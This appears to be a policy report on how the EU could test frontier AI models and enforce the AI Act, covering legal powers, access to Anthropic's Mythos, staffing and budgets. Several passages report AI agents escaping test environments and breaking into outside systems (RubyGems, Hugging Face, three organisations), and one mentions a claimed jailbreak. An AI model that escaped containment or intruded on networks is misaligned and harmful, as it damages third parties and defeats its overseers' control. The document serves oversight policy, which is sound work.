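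Progress since then has been slow. The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026) reports that 11 member states had taken concrete measures against the two companies by February 2024, and 13, just under half of the EU, by January 2026, the latest count. Far more have the means to act. According to Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026), only Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary and Croatia had no framework by March, and Croatia had proposed one.

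Part of the gap comes from the high cost of replacing Huawei equipment, which The Next Web reports was in about 60% of German 5G sites in late 2024. Fear of retaliation explains more of it. Sweden banned both Chinese companies in October 2020, and revenue in China for Ericsson, the Swedish supplier, fell by 46% the following year.

Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen concluded in January 2026 that the toolbox "didn't work on a voluntary basis". The Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would make operators remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their networks within 36 months. It would also have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported on 30 November that governments had dropped this second power. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*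 (Kitson, 2026) cites POLITICO's explanation that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Governments kept the measures against individual companies.

The claim that member states will not share security assessments is therefore too strong. They produced a common assessment of 5G in less than a year, though they then struggled for more than six years to act on it. They seem to have found the method useful, because the EU introduced a similar toolbox for the wider digital technology supply chain in February 2026 (European Commission, *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security*, 2026).

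### Where the comparison with AI fails

If governments took ten months to prepare a joint report on frontier models, as they did for 5G, it would be out of date on publication. A mobile mast stays in place for years, but a cyber test for frontier models can become too easy within months. Governments would need a standing process, with a short update every few weeks and a way to send urgent warnings in between.

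The politics also differ from the Huawei case, in which Washington pressed European governments to exclude the company and Europe had two large suppliers of its own, Ericsson and Nokia. The leading AI models are American, no European company offers one as good, and many European intelligence services depend on information from the United States. A government might hesitate to sign a report calling an American model dangerous, even if its own experts agreed.

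Intelligence services also have more to hide about AI than about 5G. The 5G assessment was mainly about what a foreign state might do to European networks. An assessment of frontier models would also touch on how European services use those models, and a frank description of how well a model attacks a certain kind of network could expose one of their methods.

Uneven action by national governments would matter less for AI than it did for Huawei. Each country had to decide separately whether to exclude Huawei, but the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model across the whole EU. Governments would still decide how far to restrict a model's use in their own ministries and armed forces.

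The national assessments on a common template are the part of the 5G process worth copying. Every three months, each agency could tell the AI Office and ENISA which kinds of systems it considered most exposed to AI-assisted attack and how confident it was. It would not have to give its sources or say whether an attack had taken place. If 15 countries put the same industrial controller near the top of their lists, the EU evaluator would know what to test next.

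## Whether the body that tests models should also enforce the law

The AI Act requires developers to hand over a model when the Commission demands it, but most early testing so far has been by invitation. Some people who want to separate testing from enforcement argue that developers will give only a technical partner that cannot fine them access to an unreleased model. Their main example is Britain's institute, which has no regulatory powers and published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within days.

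Others reply that a company can refuse an invitation, delay it or withdraw it. Farrell praises the speed of the British response but thinks it lacked a crucial power to enforce. The Decoder reported that Yoshua Bengio, who has since joined the Scientific Panel, told POLITICO he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks.

The two sides are partly worried about different situations. Testers benefit most from a developer's goodwill a few weeks before a release, when the developer can still fix its safeguards and has no legal duty to show anyone the model. Legal powers are most useful when the developer wants to hide something.

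### What the AI Office can demand, and when

*Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* set out the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models and the conditions for using those powers.

| | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information from the provider | It needs them to assess compliance, or the Scientific Panel needs them for its tasks and has given good reasons |
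| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it | It has consulted the AI Board, and either the information it has is not enough to assess compliance or it is investigating systemic risk at EU level |
| Article 93 | Require the provider to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate. Before requiring risk reduction, it must also have an Article 92 evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
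| Article 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, refused information or access, gave misleading answers or ignored a required measure |

The AI Office would normally begin a case with a letter asking for information. The letter must state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. If the answers do not show whether the company has complied, the office can test the model. When it is investigating a systemic risk, it can also test the model without first asking for information. A qualified alert from the Scientific Panel is the obvious reason to do so, but the office can act without one.

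Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask a company for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers that host it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, which would help keep the tests private. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

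On paper, a body that enforces the law can see more of a model than one that tests by invitation, which gets only the access the company offers. That access may be limited to asking the model questions, while a tester who has the weights can remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them.

The AI Office cannot get access to a model quickly. It must consult the Board before an evaluation, and the Commission must write a decision that specifies the access it wants and gives the company time to provide it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These are reasonable protections for a company that could lose billions, but an authority that followed all these steps would not publish anything in six days.

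The Commission can act faster only if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. For this it needs only a *prima facie* finding, based on how the evidence looks at first sight, that the company has broken the Act.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough. The office has held these talks since 2025, so companies were already discussing their safety practices with a body that would soon be able to fine them, though discussing a model reveals much less than handing it over.

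### Why the enforcer cannot leave all the testing to others

Article 93 rules out a complete separation between testing and enforcement. Before the Commission can make a company reduce a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation under Article 92, done by the AI Office or by experts acting on the Commission's behalf. A report from Britain's institute or from an evaluator hired by the company would not meet that condition, but it could give the AI Office a good reason to run its own test.

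The text does not attach the same condition to withdrawing a model, although withdrawal is a much harsher measure. If the Commission withdrew a company's model without testing it, the company would almost certainly argue before the Court that the decision was disproportionate.

The rules on outside experts are another reason to have more than one group of testers. To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources, and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. The company under investigation can object to the choice of expert, with reasons.

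Suppose the planned EU evaluation capacity tests a model for OpenAI under contract in March, and the Commission wants to investigate the same model in September. The contract would not automatically disqualify the evaluator, but OpenAI or one of its critics could use it to challenge the result. The Commission could avoid this dispute by choosing another evaluator. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or choose from a standing list of experts that it has approved through an open call.

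### How Europe got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and decided not to release it publicly because of the cybersecurity risk. Under the Project Glasswing programme, it gave the model to 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations. Britain's institute published its results within six days of the announcement.

The EU's authorities were in a much weaker position. The BSI had learned something about how the model worked from talks with Anthropic, but had no direct access to it. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office was in touch with Anthropic about the Code of Practice, but would not say whether they had discussed Mythos.

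LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to a European Parliament committee on 6 May that the office had talked to Anthropic without getting access. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers took effect in August.

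OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. Osborne said that OpenAI wanted to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and infrastructure, and had also started contacting member states. POLITICO reported the talks on 11 May.

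Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then invited it to arrange access to the Mythos model for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg reported the offer on 2 June. ENISA still could not use the model because the EU first had to set up secure access. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted a source close to the talks as saying that the two sides were still working out the terms.

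Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public, the American government ordered both models offline, citing a claimed jailbreak, or way around the safeguards. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, published by the Brussels think tank CEPS on 17 June 2026, describes the order as a worldwide shutdown, while The Record described more limited export restrictions.

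Washington later withdrew the restrictions, and by 7 July ENISA had gained restricted access to Mythos. In September ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Commission has been able to demand access to models since 2 August, but it does not appear to have used that power on any model, including Mythos, by early December.

### What the episode says about each side

Supporters of separate bodies for testing and enforcement can point out that Anthropic showed its most sensitive model to a British institute that could not punish the company. When Anthropic finally made an offer to the EU, the offer went to ENISA, which cannot fine AI developers, although the AI Office had also been asking.

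But ENISA had no such enforcement power in April either, and it still waited about three months for the access that Britain's institute had from the start. Lacking that power was therefore not enough to secure early access. The BSI is a less clear example because it enforces cybersecurity law in Germany, though not the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

OpenAI's offer is also some evidence against the idea that developers avoid enforcers, because Osborne wrote to the Commission less than three months before it could start fining AI companies. But OpenAI was offering a tool for defending networks. A company might let officials use its model to find holes in their own software, perhaps hoping to sell them the tool afterwards, and still resist a test of whether the model's safeguards work.

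Supporters of legal powers can point to the delay. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a three-month wait uses up much of the time defenders have to prepare. Regnier's warning about August came a few weeks before Anthropic's offer and may have encouraged it, but OpenAI's competing offer and bad publicity may also have done so. The public record does not show which mattered most.

Even so, the AI Act's powers would probably not have given the EU access to the model in April, because they had not taken effect and Anthropic had not put the model on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the Act, told POLITICO that this was why the EU had been sidelined. No European law could have overridden the American order in June either.

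The British lead has other good explanations. Britain's institute started early, had hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had already tested three frontier models before their launch. The Decoder attributes the lead mainly to this expertise, since Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice and was evidently willing to cooperate. Farrell partly credits better pay, faster hiring and the institute's direct access to senior politicians.

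The evidence slightly favours skill and established relationships, rather than the lack of enforcement powers, as the explanation. But this evidence is weak because it comes from one company and one model. The best test would be to offer the same unreleased model to two equally good teams, only one of which could fine the developer. Nobody has done that, and the AI Office has not yet had a team comparable to Britain's.

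An EU evaluator with no enforcement powers and mediocre testers would probably wait as long as ENISA did.

### Accidents before a model is on the market

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test that OpenAI meant to keep in the laboratory. The danger can therefore begin before a company releases a model, contrary to what people assume when they argue over access.

Such accidents may fall outside the AI Act. Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), states that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping". It adds that the company must comply with the Act if it later puts the model on the market. Article 2(6) also exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research.

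The exemption reasonably spares a university group trying out a new training method from writing a risk assessment for every failed prototype, but it makes less sense for an agent that can leave the laboratory by itself.

The Commission thinks the Act already covers these cases because, as it told Soares, providers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a pause to let safety research catch up, a Commission spokesperson answered that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen nevertheless promised to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to pace development.

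Lawyers are less certain. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. The Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs and should give the AI Office the political backing, money and expertise to use them. But the last power he lists is restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", and the dispute is over models still in testing.

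The Commission has at least three possible arguments. The simplest is that the exemption covers only models used "before" release, so a company that tests a model it already sells cannot claim it. Another relies on the word "sole", because a developer running safety tests a month before a launch is preparing a product as well as doing research. The developer would answer that "development" covers that preparation.

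A third argument comes from the Commission's guidelines, which, according to The Decoder, treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. If escaped agents had read the private files of a Hugging Face user in Lyon, the Commission could argue that the second condition applied. That would stretch the rule, though, because the guidelines seem to be about companies that use a model rather than companies that lose control of one.

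Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest remedy, taking a model off the market, may be the wrong one because it does nothing about models that are not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model involved and switched to another. Pandit would look at whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code of Practice, and suggests that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such limits would come much closer to preventing the next accident than a ban on sales.

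### The October enforcement test

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three outside organisations. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

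The August requests to providers of the most advanced models were more general than the October requests, which concerned particular break-ins. Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the August requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

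Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. It would then have to show only that the company had a duty to assess the danger and did not do so properly, not that the experiment itself broke the law. This is a plausible reading of Article 55, which covers risks that arise during development. But the Commission would still have to show that the duty applied to the models involved and that the company had been at least negligent. An accident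 does not prove negligence, particularly if the company had taken precautions that most experts considered adequate at the time.

In these cases, two companies disclosed embarrassing accidents and handed over documents, and both may now face investigations that could end in fines. Their lawyers may advise them to say less next time. Testers who shared an office with the investigators would be the first to lose information, because engineers would stop mentioning near misses in meetings.

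An earlier incident weakens that argument. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required. At the time, the Commission could not fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models, so fear of a fine does not explain OpenAI's silence well. Companies can also stay quiet because they face no consequences for doing so.

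The incident also suggests that the Commission already treats some testing accidents as reportable. If so, the Commission would find it awkward to accept later that the Act does not apply to them.

### A testing arm behind an information barrier

One compromise is to keep the testers close to the AI Office but stop most of what they learn from reaching the people who investigate companies. The testers would have their own managers, computers and agreements with developers. Germany's new institute faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

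The barrier between the testers and the AI Office needs exceptions. Suppose a developer lends the testers an unreleased model, and the model takes over a simulated hospital network in seven of ten attempts with its safeguards switched on. The testers could tell the developer the same day and give it two weeks to improve the safeguards. If the model still succeeded, or the developer wanted to release it anyway, the testers would send the result to the AI Office. They would report evidence of an attack on a real network to the office immediately.

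The AI Office would also need to remain free to establish the same facts itself. The testers' notes could be barred as evidence for a fine, but the company should not be able to shield a document from the office by showing it to the testers first. The office could still demand that document under Article 91 and order its own evaluation under Article 92, which would sometimes mean paying for the same test twice.

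Aviation is a useful precedent. EU law assigns air accident investigations to independent authorities whose only aim is to prevent future accidents, and it restricts what others may do with witness statements and cockpit recordings. This gives pilots a reason to tell investigators what happened. Separate authorities can still take action against an airline, even if it cooperated with the investigation.

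An airline cannot easily keep a crash secret, whereas a developer may be the only one who knows that an AI agent escaped. AI testers would therefore depend more on trust than air accident investigators do. The barrier should be in a regulation, since developers have little reason to rely on an internal Commission policy. The next director could change such a policy, or ministers might want to set it aside after a serious attack.

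### Access guaranteed by agreement

The EU could also negotiate access before anyone needs it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by experts in a personal capacity, argues that guaranteed access to frontier AI is crucial for Europe. The EU could secure access to foreign models or develop its own. The strategy concentrates on foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive.

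Beyond testing, the strategy aims to let Europeans use the best models, build economic strength with them and protect people from the shocks they may cause. A hospital's guaranteed right to use a model does not include the right to inspect its safeguards. But the same negotiations could cover both, and the EU would waste an opportunity if it bargained for access to a model without also asking for permission to test it.

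A testing agreement would have to specify how long before release the evaluator receives the model, whether it can test a version without safeguards, and what it may publish. The developer would also have to offer a new version for testing when the model's abilities change substantially, as they did with Mythos Preview. ENISA's experience suggests also settling the security arrangements in advance, since these were still delaying its access after Anthropic had offered it.

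Such an agreement would work better with the AI Act behind it, because a company that broke its promise would know that the Commission might demand access to the model anyway, perhaps on less convenient terms. Britain's institute lacks this advantage. The EU can therefore use both goodwill and compulsion, provided that officials use compulsion rarely enough that companies still gain something by cooperating.

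Only a deal with Washington could reduce the risk of another order like the one in June, but no American president is likely to give up the power to restrict a model in an emergency. A realistic aim might be an exception for a few named European testers, letting them keep examining a model while ordinary customers were cut off. The United States would also benefit, because a second team could check whether a claimed jailbreak worked.

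### Testing cyberattacks inside the AI Office

CEPS proposes the opposite of an information barrier. It wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities in-house, without relying on developers' claims about themselves. It thinks the EU has most of the laws it needs but lacks the means to apply them. ENISA had to petition a private American laboratory for weeks to see a threat to European infrastructure, and CEPS believes no regulator should be in that position.

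The proposal works best for open-weight models. Anyone can download one, so the AI Office would not need the developer to grant access, and the developer could not withdraw it. The argument that developers avoid enforcers therefore does not apply. CEPS is particularly worried about open models catching up with Mythos, so the proposal covers a large part of its concern. CEPS also wants the EU to put duties on the platforms that distribute these models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

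To test closed models, the in-house team would have to use Article 92 or ask developers for voluntary access, and developers might be less open with it than with a separate tester. However, the AI Office could use the team's results directly in enforcement, without a second test or a dispute about whether an outside expert was independent. Even if another organisation does most of the testing, the AI Office needs a few people who can run a cyber test themselves. Otherwise it would have trouble telling a careful evaluation from a careless one, or explaining either to a court.

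In-house testing creates another problem that CEPS does not discuss. Agents that the AI Office was testing could get onto the live internet, as agents did at Britain's institute, and break into a company's network. The office would then be investigating an accident it had caused, possibly while fining OpenAI for the same kind of mistake. Someone outside the office would have to handle that case, perhaps ENISA with members of the Scientific Panel who had not worked on the test.

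## Staff, pay, computing power and budget

To be credible, any organisation that tests frontier models for the EU will need security specialists, biologists, researchers who study why AI agents ignore their instructions, and engineers who can run thousands of tests without letting an agent escape the test environment. The public bodies closest to this work differ greatly in size.

| | Staff | Technical staff | Yearly budget |
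|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Over 140 (June 2026) | Most of the 40 or more people in its safety unit (June 2026) | Yearly figure not public; €46.5 million in initial funding (reported in 2025) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 250 (June 2026) | Over 100 (June 2026) | £66 million, or about €76 million (June 2026) |
| ENISA | A little over 100 (2023) | Number working on AI testing not public | About €25 million (2023) |
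| Germany's institute | Not public (December 2026) | Not public | Not public |

The AI Office's staff figures come from Virkkunen's reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The AI Security Institute publishes its budget and number of technical staff, while Bitkom gives its total staff as more than 250. ENISA's figures are approximate and cover all its cybersecurity work.

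The AI Office is further behind Britain than the staff totals suggest, because its safety unit has to review companies' documents and prepare enforcement as well as test models. Virkkunen said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, but that does not show how many could judge a test involving a biological virus.

Britain's institute will get an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spreads that over three years, it will add £40 million a year to the present £66 million.

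Computing power is a smaller problem for Europe than staff. The British institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, but an evaluator needs far less than a company training a frontier model. JUPITER, the European supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips, and an evaluator could do a lot with 500 of them. The difficulty is security, because researchers from many institutions share such machines and a developer would not put its unreleased model on one without strict isolation.

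### Why the AI Office found it hard to hire

Petropoulos and Reddel complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* (2024) that the office still had no head of its safety unit or lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up. Britain's institute had taken less than three months to hire people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies.

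Both posts were still empty in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office had attracted some strong researchers, including one from Britain's institute, but had lost at least two employees to that institute that year. It had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by December, for a total of about 160. Virkkunen's figure of "more than 140" the following June suggests that the office missed its target or lost people almost as fast as it hired them.

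Pay is the most obvious reason. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, or roughly €46,000 to €101,000. The AI Security Institute's July 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, offers most recruits £65,000 to £145,000, or about €75,000 to €167,000. EU staff pay little tax, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller. Neither employer can match the leading developers, where technical staff can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

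Permanent EU officials usually enter through competitions that can take a year or more, so the Commission tends to hire specialists as contract agents, who can normally stay for no more than six years. A specialist who spent the first two years learning to build good tests would have four left to use that skill. An EU agency can offer contract agents permanent jobs, which gives it a small advantage over the AI Office.

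The Commission generally hires only EU citizens, although its staff rules allow exceptions. This excludes most researchers from Britain, which has Europe's largest public testing team. Officials also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this was probably an unspoken political wish rather than a fixed requirement. In a small team, such pressure can still keep out strong candidates, for instance if the two best virologists who apply are both Dutch.

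Britain's institute says it can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles. But the security engineer in the July advertisement must pass vetting that normally requires five years' residence in the UK, so a researcher arriving from abroad might be eligible for other jobs at the institute but not that one.

Slow recruitment makes all these problems worse, because people who can test frontier models will usually have another offer within weeks. The AI Office took several months to hire people, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

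The office has grown since then, and a safety unit of more than 40 people is large enough to do serious work. It can also now offer recruits the chance to use legal powers over these models that no other regulator has. But the employment rules have changed little. In June 2026, Grimm's *Getting frontier access* still described the office as a cautionary example because of its rigid pay scales, months-long hiring and attention to nationality. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) reached a similar view in *AI Preparedness*, which says the office mostly had to settle for more junior employees.

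### Paying more, borrowing staff or setting up a company

Britain raised salaries within its civil service grades by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. A recruit at the lowest advertised level gets a base salary of £39,850 and an allowance of at least £25,150. At the top level the allowance is £70,395, nearly as much as the base salary. The institute pays an employer's pension contribution of 28.97% on the base salary only, so the allowance costs it less than an equal rise in base salary would.

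The Commission cannot copy this by itself, because Parliament and the Council set EU staff pay and allowances by law. They could add an allowance for AI specialists, but the Commission's competition investigators and data scientists would soon ask for one too. A contracted evaluator would be outside those pay scales and could hire non-Europeans if the terms of its funding allowed. This is the best recruitment argument for the Commission's plan.

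CFG recommends pay close to industry levels and much faster hiring, but warns that recruits from AI companies need conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. These restrictions are hard on a small team. If an evaluator hires three engineers from OpenAI and keeps them away from OpenAI's models for a year, it needs other people to test the models those engineers know best. Security clearance can take another 6 to 18 months, so the evaluator should give new staff unclassified work while they wait.

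**Secondments** would be quicker. A national cybersecurity agency or university could lend the evaluator a specialist and keep paying their salary, which would also avoid the EU pay scales. ENISA and the Commission already borrow national experts this way. But the lender loses someone it probably needs, and the specialist will eventually return to their old job. Secondments work best for particular tasks, such as designing a simulated power company, and should not fill most permanent posts. Engineers lent by a developer would be a poor choice, because they would be testing either their own employer's models or its competitors'.

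**A state-owned company** is the main proposal for Germany's institute. In an early paper, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) of the Kira Center, a German think tank, recommended a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government. Pralle and colleagues have worked out the legal details. They model the company on SPRIND, a federal company that pays for high-risk innovation projects.

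German law normally forbids organisations that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The law on SPRIND lets the company itself decide to exceed that limit when it has compelling reasons. It also lets SPRIND carry over 30% of its yearly federal funding and move the money between approved purposes. An AI institute could use this budget flexibility if a new model made its planned tests obsolete in the middle of a budget year.

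The company form brings these benefits only with a special law, as Pralle and colleagues point out. SPRIND began work in 2019 but didn't get its law until 2023. Bitkom thinks that the cabinet could found the institute's company quickly, but that the company would be limited to civil service salaries and have no access to classified material until Parliament lifted both restrictions for it.

A company would not necessarily be more independent either. The government would be its only shareholder, would appoint the managing director and could issue instructions. These powers would keep the company democratically accountable, as Pralle and colleagues point out, but a minister could also use them to delay an awkward report. The company's founding documents should therefore protect its right to choose its methods and publish its findings. A GmbH would also benefit Europe because it could bid for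 the Commission's 2027 call in its own name.

On 27 October the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the German government had no concrete plans yet for AISI's long-term organisation, staff or funding. Outside the government, Fox and Leicht suggested a budget of around €60 million a year, while Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. Bitkom wants the government to release the money only as the institute recruits first-rate staff.

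Bitkom's condition would prevent the institute from filling 200 posts with whoever was available. It could also discourage the leading researchers it is meant to attract, who will want to know that the computers and colleagues are coming before they accept a job. The government could avoid this by guaranteeing the money for the first 20 or 30 posts and attaching the condition to the rest.

### A rough budget for 100 technical staff

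Suppose the EU evaluator had 100 technical staff: 40 to assess the risk of cyberattacks, 20 for biological risks, 25 for loss of control and 15 engineers to run the shared systems. No European body has published a budget for such an organisation, but British salaries and the known cost of some tests allow a rough estimate.

| Yearly cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 people at €120,000 on average, plus 30% for pensions and social contributions: **€15.6 million** | 100 people at €200,000, plus 30%: **€26.0 million** |
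| Managers, lawyers, security and other support | 50 people at €90,000 each, including contributions: **€4.5 million** | 100 people at €110,000 each: **€11.0 million** |
| Use of developers' models | 20 model versions, 100 tests on each, 10 attempts per test at €100: **€2.0 million** | 30 versions, 200 tests on each, 10 attempts per test at €150: **€9.0 million** |
| Rented computing | 128 AI chips running all year at €3 an hour each: **€3.4 million** | 512 chips at the same price: **€13.5 million** |
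| Secure premises | €20,000 for each of 150 people, plus €1 million for isolated rooms and machines: **€4.0 million** | €25,000 for each of 200 people, plus €5 million: **€10.0 million** |
| Contractors | **€5.0 million** | **€15.0 million** |
| **Total** | **€34.5 million** | **€84.5 million** |

The low average salary is close to the middle of the British range, converted at €1.15 to the pound. The high average would let the evaluator compete for some people who now work at AI companies, though not for the best paid. The price per attempt is based on the roughly $85 that Britain's institute paid for a full run of The Last Ones. Many other tests cost much less, but the evaluator would have to repeat some tests with the safeguards switched off, and harder tests may need longer runs.

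The evaluator would use the rented chips to run open-weight models itself and to research safeguards. A public supercomputer might cost less if its operator could isolate the evaluator's work.

The figure for contractors is the least certain. The AI Office's six-lot tender comes to roughly €3 million a year. The evaluator would probably spend more because uplift studies in biology need paid volunteers, supervisors and laboratory time. It should also pay a second team to repeat some of its most important tests.

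Neither total includes start-up costs, such as fitting out a secure building, or the cost of the evaluator's own laboratory for dangerous pathogens, which could be large. The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, although that lab is meant to detect biological threats, not to test developers' models.

The British institute's budget of about €76 million is within this range, which gives the estimate some support. The institute employs more people than are included in either case, but its budget may leave out some computing costs because it has priority access to public computers. The AI Office's initial €46.5 million would also have covered the low case for a year, if the office had spent it on nothing else.

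The estimate depends heavily on pay. Paying all 100 specialists €1 million a year to match the developers would cost €130 million with contributions, more than the entire high case. Paying only the ten most senior people €500,000 each would add about €5 million to the low case and is probably the best use of extra money. Bitkom argues that the reputation of the technical director and founding team largely determines who else will join, and Britain's experience supports this.

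### Who could pay, and what they might want

Even the high case would cost about €590 million over seven years. The Commission has proposed an EU budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, so the EU can afford an evaluator if governments want one. How freely the evaluator feels it can speak depends more on the source of its money than on the amount.

**Digital Europe**, the EU programme that pays for the AI Office's current contractors, could cover the first year or two. The Commission already controls the programme, so the money could arrive quickly. But an evaluator that depended on short grants from the Commission might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed the AI Office, such as evidence that officials had overlooked a dangerous model. A contract that gave the evaluator the right to publish after a fixed period would reduce that risk.

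The EU budget from 2028 could guarantee the evaluator a set amount for all seven years, which would protect it from influence from developers and from yearly political disputes. Under the Commission's proposal, a new European Competitiveness Fund would take over the work of Digital Europe. The fund's managers may prefer projects that help European companies sell AI. Lawmakers should therefore give the evaluator a separate budget line, so that it does not have to justify its tests by their benefit to industry.

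**Member state contributions** would make the evaluator less dependent on the Commission. If governments divided a €50 million budget in proportion to GDP, Germany would pay around €12 million and the smallest countries well under €1 million. Germany and France might then expect early access to results or a say in what the evaluator tested. Voluntary contributions would make this problem worse, since any large contributor could threaten to leave. The founding agreement would have to fix each country's share and guarantee equal access to warnings.

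**Fees from providers** would spare taxpayers the cost, but letting companies choose and pay their evaluator creates a conflict of interest. Only a compulsory charge paid to the EU would avoid this. Even then, the evaluator's income should not depend on how many models it tests, or it would lose money when a developer postponed a release for safety reasons.

Gifts can create the same dependence as fees. According to HM Treasury, Britain's biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the government's own investment in it. This may be a good deal for a laboratory that uses AI to look for new diseases, but an evaluator that accepted such credits would depend on those companies for what it needs to test their models. It could accept free access to a model for a particular test, but it should be able to pay for all its essential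 work itself.

The evaluator would be most independent if it were funded through a seven-year EU budget line, which a compulsory charge on providers could partly replenish. Digital Europe could fund it through 2027, and governments could pay for extra work that mainly concerned their own infrastructure.

### One shared evaluator or several national ones

If five countries each built an evaluator with 100 technical staff, the total cost would be between about €170 million and €420 million a year. Europe could pay for this but probably couldn't find the 500 technical specialists needed, roughly five times as many as Britain's institute has. The five evaluators would also bid against one another for staff. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small even for the AI Office alone.

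Five evaluators with 20 specialists each would need the same number of technical staff as one with 100, but each would be more vulnerable to losing a few people. If they divided the work in the same way, each would have eight people for cyberattacks, four for biology, five for loss of control and three to run the systems. If a developer hired two of the biologists, that evaluator would lose half its biology team. If all five ran the full set of tests, together they would also spend €10 million to €45 million a year on using models, compared with €2 million to €9 million for a single evaluator.

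A single evaluator could let people specialise and give them colleagues who understood their work, which may help recruitment as much as a higher salary. It should not require all staff to move to Brussels. Transformer reports that European AI experts often prefer to live in cities such as Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona. Offices in two or three of those cities would cost more to secure but make hiring easier, as long as the staff shared one budget, one set of tests and one director.

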